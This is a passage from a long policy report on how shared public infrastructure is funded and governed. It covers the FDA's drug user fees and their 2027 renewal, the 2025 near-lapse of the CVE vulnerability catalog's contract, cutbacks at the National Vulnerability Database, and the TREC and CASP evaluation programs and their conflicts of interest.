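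The fees also affect which work has secure funding. By law, the FDA can spend them on reviewing applications and monitoring the safety of approved drugs, but not on most other enforcement after approval or on checking advertisements for drugs already on sale. Those tasks depend on appropriations or other funds. A regulator funded this way could become well staffed for the work companies want but understaffed for the work they would rather avoid, even if every reviewer were honest.

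Defenders point to several safeguards. The FDA pools the fees, so no reviewer's pay depends on a particular company. A company pays the application fee on submission, whatever the decision. Approving more drugs does not raise the annual target, because the formula fixes the total and divides it among however many products there are. These rules deal well with the cruder objection that a company could buy an approval, but they do much less about the FDA negotiating its goals jointly with industry.

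The safeguards against that are publicity and Congress. The FDA publishes minutes of the talks and takes public comments, and Congress can change the deal. In 2002 Congress responded to critics by authorizing more money for the FDA's drug safety office. The current proposal also includes outside assessments. According to *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, the main one is supposed to recommend ways to reduce missed deadlines and "complete responses", the letters in which the FDA declines to approve an application as it stands. The Chamber argues that too many of these letters go to drugs that the agency eventually approves. That may be true, but an assessment designed to reduce refusals does little to stop the FDA from approving drugs too easily.

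Industry does not always get what it asks for. It asked the FDA to simplify the rules for starting clinical trials as part of the 2026 deal, but the agency refused to negotiate on this, according to the American Action Forum's *PDUFA VIII* (2026).

### The renewal due in 2027

The present authority expires on September 30, 2027. The FDA and industry finished their technical talks in May 2026, and the FDA published the proposed commitment letter in August. It must send its final recommendations to Congress by January 15, 2027.

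The new agreement would reduce the program's base revenue by about $48 million, mainly through administrative savings. It would also halve the application fee for companies that include data from an early-stage trial begun in the United States, and limit the small-business waiver to US-based companies. The administration wanted these "America First" terms. The American Action Forum doubts they will change where companies run trials and questions whether industrial policy belongs in a law meant to fund drug review. The government of the day can therefore put pressure on a fee program, as can the companies that pay the fees.

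Some officials have questioned the fees. Pink Sheet's *Debate On FDA User Fee Reauthorization Begins To Take Shape* reports that Grace Graham, an FDA deputy commissioner, repeated Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s criticisms and called for reform to ensure public trust. By November 2025 the administration seemed to have set aside these concerns, according to BioCentury's *As PDUFA VIII talks begin, FDA wants ‘America First’ on the table* (2025). At the April 2026 consultation, consumer groups were still asking for more transparency and data access for independent researchers (FDA summary, 2026).

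Because the bill matters to so many people, lawmakers can also use it to bargain for other things, and BioCentury expects some to do so. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, notes that they can use it to legislate on almost anything the FDA does. A senior FDA official said in November 2026 that the midterm election results would probably not affect renewal (RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*). If Congress misses the deadline, the FDA can keep reviewers at work for a while on fees it has already collected, but the proposed agreement would lower the maximum reserve it may hold in later years.

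## The CVE software vulnerability catalog, hours from losing its contract in 2025

On April 15, 2025, users of the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalog, a public list of security flaws in software and hardware, learned that the contract for running it would expire the next day. Drug companies, by comparison, know years in advance when the FDA's authority to collect fees will expire. The US government extended the CVE contract in time and later renegotiated it, but has kept the new terms secret.

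### How a flaw gets its number

Before 1999, each maker of security tools named flaws in its own way. *CVE at a Crossroads* (Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek, 2025) quotes an example from the paper that proposed the catalog. A flaw discovered in 1991 let intruders reach shared files by guessing an internal code. One database labeled it "nfs-guess", and a scanning program called it "NFS file handle guessing check". A public advisory covered it together with other flaws, under the name of the patches that fixed them. Anyone who used all three had to compare the descriptions to see that they covered the same flaw.

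A CVE identifier gives everyone the same name for a software vulnerability. It combines a year with a serial number, as in CVE-2024-43573, a Windows flaw that Microsoft fixed in 2024. Its record describes the flaw and the products it affects.

Suppose a researcher discovers that a video-call program lets strangers switch on a user's camera, and tells the company that makes it. If the company is a CVE Numbering Authority, an organization that can assign CVE numbers within an agreed area, it reserves a number while its engineers write a fix. When the fix is ready, the company publishes a record with the number, a description and the affected versions. Scanning programs download the record, and a hospital that uses such a program finds out which of its computers need the update. If no numbering authority covers the product, the researcher can ask for a number from MITRE, the nonprofit that operates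 the catalog.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, is the catalog's only sponsor. It pays MITRE to maintain the website and database, bring in new numbering authorities and administer the rules. A 24-member board, made up largely of people from US software companies, nominally directs the program's strategy, but Leiserson and colleagues point out that it has no legal standing and can only make recommendations to MITRE.

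By August 2026 there were more than 530 numbering authorities, including software companies, research groups and national cybersecurity agencies, according to Government Executive's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026). They do most of the program's work, largely as volunteers. The Record's *Future of CVE Program in limbo* reports that the federal contract paid for the website and about a dozen analysts. US tax dollars had paid for about 2,264 of the nearly 23,500 records added in six months of 2025, or just under 10 percent. The government's money mattered mainly because it paid for the shared numbers and rules that made everyone else's records compatible.

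### April 15 and 16, 2025

MITRE's contract with CISA was worth $57.8 million. It was due to end on April 16, 2025, with an option to extend to March 16, 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Throws Lifeline to CVE Program with Last-Minute Contract Extension* (2025). The contract also covered other work, including a companion list of common coding errors, so the cost of CVE alone is not public.

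On April 15, a letter to the CVE board from Yosry Barsoum, a MITRE vice president, leaked. Barsoum warned that the contract would expire the next day and that a break in service could harm national vulnerability databases, security tools and critical infrastructure. He also wrote that the government was making "considerable efforts" to keep MITRE in its role. MITRE told KrebsOnSecurity (2025) that the CVE website would stay up but would get no new records.

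CISA reversed course and exercised the 11-month option about 17 hours after the letter became public, according to CyberScoop's *CVE Foundation eyes year-end launch following 11th-hour rescue of MITRE program*. Shortly before, several board members had announced the CVE Foundation, a nonprofit they hoped would take over the program with money from companies and several governments. Its website was less than a day old, but the group had been planning for about a year, and Leiserson and colleagues date the foundation to August 2024.

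CISA denied that the program had been short of money. In *Statement from Matt Hartman on the CVE Program*, its acting cybersecurity chief blamed a "contract administration issue" and stressed that the contract never lapsed. A CISA official later attributed the delay to a broad internal review of contracts. But Barsoum said the agency had found "incremental funding" to keep the program going. Both accounts could be true if CISA had the money but had not yet committed it to the contract.

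Users had good reason to take the warning seriously. The Trump administration was cutting CISA's budget and staff, and Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem had said the agency should be smaller, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025). MITRE was laying off 442 people after the administration canceled more than $28 million of its contracts. But no public evidence shows that any official decided to end CVE. If CISA's account is right, the catalog came within hours of stopping because nobody had signed the extension.

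### Why users could respond within a day

CVE's users reacted quickly because the loss would soon have affected them. The catalog was adding about 130 records a day, and each day without new ones would have left more flaws that users' tools could not identify. Most of NBII's users, by contrast, could still get the data from its owners.

CVE's users were also well organized. Hundreds of numbering authorities already worked together, and security staff follow vulnerability news as part of their jobs. Jen Easterly, a former CISA director, compared CVE to libraries' Dewey Decimal System to explain the problem to outsiders. The users' request was also simple. CISA could save the catalog by exercising an option it already had, whereas OTA's supporters had needed majorities in both chambers of Congress.

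The effect of the outcry is harder to judge. Barsoum's letter suggests that officials were already trying to settle the contract, and people close to the program told KrebsOnSecurity that its funding had previously been in doubt until the last minute. The protests probably hurried a decision that CISA might have made anyway.

### Who should run the catalog

Pete Allor, a board member and co-founder of the CVE Foundation, told CyberScoop in 2025 that dozens of companies and four governments outside the United States had pledged support. He hoped the foundation would start operating by December. Easterly accused the founders of a conflict of interest because they had secretly planned a replacement for the CVE program while sitting on its board. She wanted the government to keep paying for the program and independent people to govern it.

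CISA also opposed a private takeover. Its executive assistant director, Andersen, argued in *The Mandate, Mission, and Momentum to lead the CVE Program* that private organizations would have conflicts of interest. CISA (2025) argued more specifically in a strategy paper that software companies may want to disclose fewer flaws to protect their reputations. This is a real danger if software companies control the budget. But they already assign the CVE numbers for most of the flaws in their own products, so government sponsorship does not remove the conflict.

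The conflict would be worst under a fee for each record, because a company could then save money by not reporting a flaw. TAIR's staff rejected submission fees for a similar reason. A foundation funded by several governments would avoid much of this problem, and CISA said in the same paper that it was evaluating ways to diversify funding. By October 2025, CISA had announced no plan to fund the program after the extension ended the following March.

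### A protected budget line and a secret contract

On January 21, 2026, with less than two months of the extension left, the CVE Board (2026) heard that there was "no funding cliff in March" and that planning extended well beyond March. CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract. According to CSO's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026), the program also appears to have moved to a protected line in CISA's budget. Allor said that CVE used to compete for leftover money and that CISA now funds it ahead of optional projects. The foundation began to reconsider its plans, and Allor questioned why it should fight the program when it could work with it.

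The new arrangement is probably safer, but this rests on Allor's understanding and on sources CSO did not name. A protected line in an agency's budget also gives limited protection, because CISA can change its priorities and Congress can cut the agency's total.

Outsiders cannot check the contract's details. The CVE Board (2025) began collecting questions for CISA about funding in May 2025, soon after the scare. At the January meeting a member asked again to see the contract, and MITRE's staff again said they could not provide it. CSO reported that a Freedom of Information Act request for the contract had gone unanswered, and one of its sources described "a mystery contract with a mystery number". Users do not know when the contract ends or what MITRE has to deliver under it.

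Secrecy also makes it harder to judge the service. In September 2026 CISA published a plan to improve the quality of CVE records and promised to sustain the program "into the foreseeable future". In *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026), Caitlin Condon of the security company VulnCheck said the program could already measure many of the proposed signs of success but did not share the results.

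### The fallbacks that grew after the scare

The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, launched its own vulnerability database in the spring of 2025. EU law already required one, so the CVE funding scare drew attention to the project but did not cause it. The database uses CVE identifiers, so it would soon have trouble with new flaws if CVE stopped issuing identifiers.

ENISA's coordinating role could be a better fallback. ENISA became a numbering authority in 2024 and a "root" in November 2025. As a root, it brings European organizations into the program and oversees the quality of their records. About a fifth of all numbering authorities are in Europe. ENISA now wants to become a top-level root, with the same rank as CISA and MITRE. Its staff are learning to do some of MITRE's work while MITRE is still there to help.

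Other groups prepared for the CVE system to break down completely. Luxembourg's computer incident response center helped develop the Global CVE Allocation System (GCVE), which lets independent organizations issue their own identifiers. VulnCheck reserved blocks of CVE numbers so that it could keep assigning them if the central system failed. CSO reported early discussions about amending the EU's Cyber Resilience Act to refer to an identifier managed by ENISA instead of CVE. This change would protect Europe from decisions in Washington but could again leave one flaw with several names.

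### What a copy of the catalog could not do

Anyone can download the whole catalog from GitHub, a website for sharing software and data, so a shutdown would not have destroyed the old records. It is harder to keep hundreds of organizations using the same list. Socket, a security company, noted that numbering authorities could have kept assigning identifiers without MITRE, but expected their cooperation to fragment.

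| Task | Possible substitute for MITRE | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up an old flaw | Any downloaded copy | Copies would diverge as people corrected them |
| Numbering a new flaw in an authority's own product | Numbers the authority had already reserved | The numbers would run out, and there would be no central list for the records |
| Numbering a flaw that no authority covers | A company with spare numbers, such as VulnCheck | Two companies might number the same flaw |
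| Admitting new authorities | ENISA and the other roots | Somebody would have to settle overlaps between them |
| Chasing late records | Volunteers | They could not discipline an authority that ignored them |

The last task arises when a company mentions a CVE number in a public warning before it has published the record. MITRE's *Contacting the CVE Program* has a form for reporting such cases. The same page lets people request numbers, suggest corrections and apply to become numbering authorities. These requests need staff to answer them, which a downloaded copy of the catalog does not provide.

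Even a small change to old data takes coordination. In January 2026 the CVE program was preparing to standardize the date format in its historical records. The change would make many records look recently revised, so the staff warned numbering authorities and the makers of scanning programs in advance. If several organizations had been maintaining separate copies, each would have had to make the same change and explain it to its own users.

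A successor might also need MITRE's permission to keep using the name CVE, which is a MITRE trademark. Leiserson and colleagues complain that the status of the program's intellectual property is unclear, and they want CISA to publish more about it.

### The attempt to write CVE into law

CISA has the legal authority to run CVE, but no law specifically tells it to. Moira Bergen, a Democratic staff member of the House Homeland Security Committee, said the lack of such a law makes it harder for Congress to hold the agency accountable, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*. In 2026, two Democratic representatives, Delia Ramirez of Illinois and George Whitesides of California, proposed an amendment to the annual defense bill that would have written CVE into law. Other bills would do the same for the US center for AI evaluation.

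The amendment would have put the program under CISA's direct control and replaced its board with a new 15-member board, according to an analysis for the security company runZero (2026) by Tod Beardsley, a CVE board member who used to work at CISA. CISA, NIST and the top-level roots would have had up to seven permanent seats. CISA's director would have appointed the other members, who at the start would have included at least five from the old board. The director could have removed members only for specific causes, such as neglect of duty. CISA and NIST would also have had to write a ten-year modernization plan.

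Any money that Congress appropriated for CVE would have stayed available until CISA spent it, and CISA could have accepted voluntary contributions from abroad. These rules would have helped with expiring budgets and dependence on a single funder, but they would not have forced an official to sign a contract extension on time, which was the problem in April 2025. A legal duty to run the catalog might have done more, because CISA would have had to explain any lapse to Congress.

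The amendment never got a vote in the full House because the House Rules Committee, which decides which amendments members can debate, did not select it. The House passed the defense bill in July (House Republican Conference, *House Republicans Pass FY2027 NDAA to Rebuild America’s Arsenal of Freedom*, 2026), but without the amendment. Beardsley noted that the Senate's version did not mention CVE either, so supporters could not count on the two chambers to take it up when they negotiated their differences.

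CISA's response to the proposal was mixed. Lindsey Cerkovnik, who led its vulnerability response branch, told a conference in August that it would be "very helpful" to recognize the program's importance in law, but she worried about rules that specified too closely how CISA should run it. She gave the example of a new pilot program that would let selected AI companies assign CVE numbers to the flaws they find with their own models. CVE might then need AI experts in its leadership, and a law that fixed who could serve on the board might make it harder to add them. She did not claim that the amendment would block the pilot.

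The board had raised a similar objection in January to an earlier draft from Congress. Members said that flexibility had helped the program work well and that, as far as they knew, nobody had consulted its staff about the text. These are good arguments against fixing board seats and admission rules in a statute, but much weaker ones against a short law requiring CISA to keep the catalog running and free to use.

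But a short law would disappoint some people inside the program. Beardsley wants the board to have the power to make MITRE improve the website and the quality of records, which probably requires a more detailed law. He also worries that formal US control could lead other countries to set up their own numbering systems, although he points out that they cooperate readily with NOAA and NASA.

Without a law, the program depends heavily on the commitment of individual officials, who may leave. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in October that Cerkovnik would start a new job in November (*CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*).

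### The National Vulnerability Database does less

NIST runs a separate service, the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which adds details to each CVE record, such as a severity score, the type of coding error and a list of affected products. NIST calls this work enrichment. Many people read CVE records through the NVD and assume the two are the same. FDA guidance refers medical device makers to the NVD for monitoring vulnerabilities.

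A contract for staff to add scores and product lists to NVD records lapsed in early 2024. New records continued to arrive, but many no longer got these additions. NIST eventually found money to restart the work but never cleared the backlog. Because the service got worse gradually, the NVD's users had no single deadline to campaign against.

On April 15, 2026, exactly a year after MITRE's warning, NIST (2026) stopped trying to enrich every record. It now prioritizes flaws that attackers are known to have used and flaws in software that the federal government uses or that is classified as critical, according to SC Media. Other flaws still appear in the database but have the lowest priority. NIST also stopped scheduling work on backlogged records from before March 2026, and it no longer routinely adds its own severity score if the numbering authority has provided one. Users can email NIST to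 request analysis of a particular flaw, which it will do "as resources allow".

NIST attributes the change to the number of new records, which rose 263 percent between 2020 and 2025. Its staff enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45 percent more than in any earlier year. Growth cannot fully explain the backlog, which began around the time the contract lapsed, but because of that growth, restoring the old staffing would not be enough. Starks reports that the CVE program had published more than 67,000 records in 2026 by mid-September, partly because of AI. At its 2025 pace, NIST would have needed about 19 months to enrich them all.

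Some of this work may not need NIST. Leiserson and colleagues argue that companies know their own products better than government analysts do, and many companies already provide the details. CISA found in August 2025 that 79.9 percent of recently active numbering authorities included severity scores and error types, up 9.4 percentage points in a year. But a company has a reason to play down a flaw in its own product, and NIST's separate score used to provide an outside check.

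The missing product lists may cause more trouble. Tom Alrich, who leads a working group on software identifiers, told Starks that a large and growing share of new CVE records name the affected software in a form that computers cannot read. NIST's analysts used to supply many of the machine-readable names. If neither the company nor NIST supplies one for the video-call program, the hospital's scanner could miss the camera flaw even though the flaw has a CVE number.

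## Two long-running public tests of computer systems: TREC and CASP

NIST, which scaled back its vulnerability database in 2026, has also run a yearly test of search software since 1992. In this test, the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), research groups try their systems on the same documents and questions, and people hired by NIST judge the results. Every two years since 1994, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) has tested programs that predict the shapes of proteins. Both resemble the new AI evaluation centers more closely than a database or a standards panel does, because their main product is a fair comparison of other people's systems. Unlike TREC, which belongs to a federal agency, CASP has relied on research grants and has had to replace its funder twice.

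### How TREC began

By the 1980s, academic researchers had statistical methods for ranking documents by relevance, but only small collections to test them on. The largest in common use had about 12,000 documents. DIALOG, a company that sold searches of large databases, would not adopt computer scientist Gerard Salton's methods because nobody had shown that they worked on collections of realistic size. This history comes from *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010), which NIST commissioned. Companies were reluctant to build a large public collection themselves because others could use it without contributing.

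The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) eventually paid for a test collection, which it asked Donna Harman, a researcher at NIST, to create for its own text-search program. Harman wanted a million documents of several kinds. Language Log's *TREC* (2025), a recollection by someone who helped assemble them, describes truckloads of computer tapes in incompatible formats and negotiations over the right to distribute the contents. Harman then persuaded DARPA to let outsiders use the collection and to fund a workshop. About 25 groups took part in the first TREC, searching roughly 750,000 documents.

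DARPA did not remain the main payer for long. Rowe and colleagues' cost figures, in 2009 dollars, show other agencies taking over.

| Years | NIST | DARPA | Other federal agencies | Outside government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–1993 | none recorded | $2.1 million | none recorded | $0.1 million |
| 1994–2002 | $6.0 million | $3.5 million | $3.6 million | $1.0 million |
| 2003–2009 | $5.2 million | $0.3 million | $6.5 million | $0.8 million |

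The other agencies included the National Security Agency and the Central Intelligence Agency, which have large collections of text to search. The total averaged about $1.5 million a year, of which NIST paid about $600,000. TREC could run on so little because volunteers, mostly from universities, coordinate its tracks and often supply the documents.

### One yearly cycle

A track is a search problem with its own documents and rules. In a typical year, the program committee chooses the tracks in early winter, and participants receive the documents by spring. They get the test questions, called topics, only a few weeks before their results are due, so they have little time to adapt their systems to the questions. A topic describes what a user wants to know, such as which cities have banned gas stoves in new buildings and why. Each group sends NIST a "run", often a ranked list of up to 1,000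 documents per topic.

To score the runs, NIST needs to know which documents are relevant to each topic. At one document a minute, a person working full time would need about six years to read 750,000 documents for a single topic. NIST therefore uses pooling, a method that Karen Spärck Jones and Keith van Rijsbergen proposed in Britain in 1975 but never had the money to carry out. NIST takes the top documents from many runs and removes the duplicates, and its assessors read only what is left. If 40 runs each contribute 100 documents, the pool has at most 4,000, and usually far fewer because systems find many of the same documents. NIST counts every document outside the pool as irrelevant.

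According to Soboroff and Awad's *The 34th Text REtrieval Conference* (2026), most of the assessors are retired intelligence analysts. At first they marked each document relevant or irrelevant. Many tracks now use a scale, such as the 0-to-4 scale in the *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026).

A common score is average precision, which rewards a system for putting relevant documents near the top. For a topic with *R* relevant documents,

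AP = (1/*R*) × (1/*r*₁ + 2/*r*₂ + … + *R*/*r*ᵣ),

where *r*₁ is the rank of the first relevant document in the list, *r*₂ the rank of the second, and so on. A relevant document that the system misses adds zero. If a topic has three relevant documents and a system ranks them 1st, 3rd and 6th, its score is (1 + 2/3 + 3/6)/3, or 0.72. A system that ranks them 4th, 5th and 6th scores 0.38. NIST averages the scores over all topics.

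NIST returns the scores in the fall, and the groups usually meet in November to discuss what worked and what failed. NIST's *TREC Lingo*, a guide for newcomers, says that "there is no such thing as 'winning' TREC", and participants may not use their results in advertising. This probably makes companies more willing to enter experimental systems, since a competitor cannot publicize their bad scores.

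### What the 2010 study found

Rowe and colleagues at the research institute RTI International compared the real world with a hypothetical one without TREC. They surveyed search researchers and asked those in the United States what TREC had been worth to their organizations, starting with a dollar amount and raising or lowering it until each person's answer changed. Researchers at companies mostly estimated what they would have spent to get equally good products without TREC. Academics could not have spent more, so they mostly estimated the labor they would have wasted.

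US respondents reported benefits totaling $105 million for 1992–2009. Scaling this up to cover organizations that had not responded raised the total to $153 million. After discounting at 7 percent a year, the benefits were 3.35 times the costs without the scaling and 5.07 times with it.

These ratios are much less certain than their two decimal places suggest. RTI recruited respondents through the mailing lists of TREC and of a society for search researchers, and it acknowledged that the sample was somewhat biased toward people who had benefited. Only 93 of the 404 respondents said they worked for US organizations. Of these, 28 worked for companies, yet company researchers reported 86 percent of the benefits. The companies' reported total rose from $2.3 million in 1996 to $8.6 million in 1998, which suggests that a few large estimates strongly affected the result.

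The costs are uncertain too. The study records only $61,000 in program costs for 1997, although 51 groups took part that year, so some spending is probably missing. Its text also gives the total investment as $41.7 million, but its table adds up to $29.0 million. Link, Rowe and Wood (2011) later used about $29 million, which supports the table. Even at the higher figure, the benefits would be more than twice the costs.

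A harder problem is that the study assumed no similar program would have appeared in 18 years without NIST, though it conceded that another government agency might eventually have created one. If a substitute had started in 2000, most of the later benefits would not be due to TREC. On the other hand, the ratios leave out the benefits to people who simply used a better search engine. Survey respondents credited TREC with 32 percent of the improvement in web search between 1999 and 2009. That seems high, because Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, told RTI that TREC had less influence on web search after the early 2000s, when its collections fell behind those of the search companies.

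The answers about use are more convincing than the dollar figures, because people can remember what they did more easily than they can estimate its value in dollars. Three-quarters of the US respondents had published papers using TREC collections, and 47 percent had used them for tasks that TREC never studied.

### Why old collections stay usable, and where they fail

A researcher with a new search method can download an old collection, run the same topics and compare the results with the stored judgments, without anyone having to hire assessors again. In 1997, Chris Buckley and colleagues ran each year's version of Salton's system on the 1992 collection and found that it had improved by an average of 20 to 25 percent a year.

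The method works only if the pool contains nearly all the relevant documents. Otherwise, a new system could lose points for finding a relevant document that nobody had judged. In 1998 Justin Zobel tested this by taking one run at a time, deleting from the answer key every relevant document that only that run had found, and rescoring the run as if it had not contributed to the pool. In the 1996 collection, including those documents raised a run's score by only 0.5 percent on average and 3.5 percent at most, so a system that had not taken part would have received almost the same score as if it had.

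However, Zobel's test cannot rule out a problem with much newer systems. Search programs from one period tend to make similar mistakes, so a system built decades later might score too low because it found many relevant documents that all of them had missed.

Pools also fail when they are too shallow for the size of the collection. In 2005, one common kind of document filled the pools of a large collection, so the judgments were biased against systems that found less common kinds. NIST has since tried several ways of choosing documents to judge, but Soboroff and Awad write that these methods can favor the systems that took part, cause logistical problems, or both.

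Generated text is the most serious difficulty for TREC today. Assessors may already have judged the documents in a new system's ranked list, but a chatbot writes new sentences each time. TREC's assessors list "nuggets", facts or questions that a good answer should cover, and match each answer's sentences to them. They also check whether the cited documents support the sentences. These judgments do not apply to the next system's answers, so the collections cannot be reused as they can for ranked lists.

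In 2026 TREC began testing whether language models can do some of this judging. Teams in its AutoJudge track submit automatic judgments before the human ones are available, and the organizers compare the two. If the automatic judges prove reliable, old collections could be used to score new answers cheaply. NIST's *Call for Track Proposals for TREC 2027* (2026) still treats automatic judging as a research topic and warns that agreement with past TREC rankings is not enough to validate it.

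### TREC in 2025 and 2026

TREC was still active in 2025, with ten tracks and 73 participating groups from 23 countries. That was up from 46 groups in 2023 but below the peak of 121 in 2011. The groups met online on December 11 and 12 instead of in November, probably because of the federal shutdown. The shutdown lasted 43 days and ended on November 12, according to AERA's *Federal Government Shutdown Ends, Funding and Data Activities Resume* (2025). Soboroff and Awad mention an "uncertain and challenging calendar" but don't give the reason.

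NIST reduced the number of tracks to seven for 2026. Its *Call for Participation* also reports that two sister programs, for video and for language processing, have been merged back into TREC. NIST scheduled an in-person meeting at its Maryland campus for November 16–18.

The 2027 call shows clearer signs of strain. NIST hopes to pay for human judging in as many tracks as possible but cannot predict how much it can afford. Every proposal must therefore include a plan for writing topics and judging results "that does not rely on NIST resources", and all current tracks must apply again. NIST could go on running TREC while other organizations pay for more of the judging. Universities with grants could probably pay for it in some tracks, but well-funded subjects would have an advantage over equally important ones.

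### CASP's blind test

A protein is a chain of small units called amino acids that folds into a particular shape. The shape affects what the protein does and which drugs can attach to it. Biologists can measure the shape in the laboratory, but this is often slow and expensive, so they also use programs that predict it from the sequence of amino acids.

CASP tests these programs on structures that laboratories have recently measured or are about to measure, but have not published. Suppose a laboratory expects to publish the structure of a virus protein in September. In May it gives the sequence to CASP, which posts it online. Research groups submit their predicted shapes, called models, and CASP compares them with the measured structure when it becomes available. Nobody can look up the answer or train a program on it beforehand, and CASP gets new structures for every round. Developers of AI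 systems, by contrast, have often had to worry that their test questions had leaked.

One of CASP's main scores for single proteins shows how closely the predicted chain fits the measured one. A computer lays one over the other and finds the percentage of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a meter) of their correct positions. The score is the average of the four percentages. A prediction with 60, 80, 95 and 100 percent would score about 84 out of 100.

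Outside scientists, called assessors, interpret the results. They can add new measures, but where possible they also apply the previous round's measures, so that a change of method does not look like progress. CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques for Protein* (2026) lists assessors at institutions in five countries. Assessors may not submit predictions in the parts they judge, and participants may not contact them directly.

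The 2024 round drew more than 100 groups, which submitted over 120,000 models of more than 150 structures. A structure loses most of its value as a blind test once it is public, since later programs may have trained on it. CASP therefore needs new donations of unpublished structures for every round, whereas a TREC collection can remain useful for decades.

### How CASP judged AlphaFold

In 2018, CASP found for the first time that programs had correctly predicted the overall fold of most of its proteins. Two years later Google DeepMind, an AI company, entered AlphaFold 2, which matched experimental accuracy on about 70 of nearly 100 sequences, according to The Decoder, a news site. Because CASP used structures that were not yet public, skeptics had little reason to ask whether the system had learned the answers, as they would have if DeepMind had announced strong results on public structures.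 Biologists could also compare AlphaFold 2's results with 26 years of earlier ones.

CASP has also shown where such systems fall short. Accuracy on groups of proteins bound together rose sharply in 2022, but the 2024 results suggested a plateau in some important areas. In the 2024 tests, deep learning, the kind of AI behind AlphaFold, was usually no better than older methods at predicting the structures of RNA and DNA, although some developers had said it had solved the problem. Both kinds of method failed badly when no similar structure was known.

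The organizers therefore filled the 2026 round with difficult cases, including antibodies attached to their targets and proteins embedded in cell membranes. Mao and Yang (2026) reported for China's Xinhua news agency, in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took first place in several categories. The team's system runs several prediction programs and picks the best of the resulting models. First place shows that the team beat the other entrants, but not how close its models came to the measured structures.

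### Two funding crises

The US National Library of Medicine, part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), used to fund CASP along with other shared scientific resources. In 2007 it moved millions of dollars from grants for such infrastructure to research on new methods, according to Akst's *Funding Cuts Threaten Big Data*. TAIR, the plant database, lost its grants for a similar reason.

By September 2012 the change was threatening CASP and four other resources, which Bio-IT World's *Databases Fight NIH Funding Cuts* (2012) names:

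- Protégé, software for building structured scientific vocabularies
- BioMagResBank, a store of magnetic resonance data on biological molecules
- Repbase, a collection of repeated DNA sequences
- REBASE, a database of enzymes that cut DNA

The databases' users protested. A journal editor told *Nature* that journals could not host all the data behind their papers, so losing the databases would damage the scientific record. CASP had less stored data to lose, but without money it could not have run new tests.

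Another part of NIH, the National Institute of General Medical Sciences, took over CASP's funding. NIH's records date the institute's grant from June 15, 2012, three months before the press reports, so the rescue may have begun before the public knew CASP was at risk. The grant went to the University of California, Davis, where part of CASP's team works. It paid $638,990 in fiscal 2021, according to NIH's *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*. Two years at that rate would cost about $1.28 million, or roughly $8,500 for each structure in the 2024 round. That figure excludes the experiments, which were paid for by the laboratories that measured the structures.

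This grant lasted 13 years and ended on May 31, 2025, without a renewal in place. Then Google DeepMind reportedly gave CASP money to continue. It is unclear who will pay for later rounds. CASP's website still named the NIH institute as a sponsor in late 2026, but the notice may be left over from the old grant.

CASP did not miss a round after its grant ended. Registration for the 2026 test opened ten months later, on March 31, and the prediction season was over by September 11. The organizers presented the results in Rome at the end of November. The two-year schedule helped, because the grant ended between rounds. If it had ended a year earlier, in the middle of the 2024 prediction season, finding a new funder in time would have been much harder.

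### An agency program and a grant-funded one

TREC has had a more stable institutional host than CASP. Voorhees noted in *TREC* around 2010 that NIST has its own authorization and annual appropriation. The agency's budget was then about $1 billion, and it had spent $1.3 million on TREC in 2009, so it could continue the program without asking Congress for a separate budget line. The program's managers also did not have to persuade reviewers every few years that a familiar test was still exciting research.

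This protection depends on NIST continuing to spend the money. NIST can cut the budget for assessors without closing TREC, and users may not notice the loss for several years. A federal shutdown can also stop NIST's staff from working. CASP's university team can keep working through a shutdown on an existing grant, though NIH may not be able to award a new one.

A grant can end suddenly, but its holder is freer to look for other money. CASP was able to move from one part of NIH to another, and then accept outside help, while keeping its founders and methods. TREC has also had several funders, but NIST employees run it, so a new owner would have to replace them or hire them away. The new owner would also need to be neutral. Researchers told RTI that NIST's position as an unbiased third party was part of TREC's appeal, and that a private organization probably could not have arranged such a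 workshop.

Other groups have copied both designs, so public testing would not end if TREC or CASP closed. A TREC track on searching across languages became a separate European program, CLEF, in 2000. Bigler, a science writer at the NIH institute that funded CASP, says CASP inspired a test for predicting how proteins attach to each other and another for predicting what proteins do. But these programs test other problems, and a new program could not continue CASP's record of results, which began in 1994, unless it kept the old measures.

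### Can a company pay for a test of its own system?

A gift from Google DeepMind creates an obvious conflict of interest, because CASP judges AlphaFold and programs built on it. The company is also linked to CASP's governance through John Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold and sits on CASP's scientific advisory board. David Baker, whose laboratory develops rival programs, sits on the board too. The board would be hard to fill without such people, because the field is specialized.

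A donor would have trouble changing a score, because outside laboratories measure the structures. CASP also publishes all the predictions, so a rival who suspected unfair scoring could recalculate the results. A donor could still gain an unfair advantage by seeing the structures early, which is a good reason to deny the donor's staff access to them.

A more realistic danger is that a donor influences the choice of subjects, as with the fees that drug companies pay the FDA. An organizer who needs another gift might choose more of the proteins that the donor's system handles well, or describe its failures gently. There is no sign of this in the 2026 round, since CASP aimed it at the weaknesses of deep learning. But a good list of those weaknesses also helps a company improve its product, so the choice of difficult cases does not prove that the donor had no influence.

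TREC has had a milder form of the same conflict, because the National Security Agency both helped pay for it and took part. The agency had little to gain from a flattering score because it was not selling a search engine, and several other agencies were also paying. The risk is greater for CASP if one company pays most of the bill, because offending that company could lose the organizers most of their funding. It would be safer for competing companies to pay into a common fund, especially if none of them could choose the structures or the assessors.

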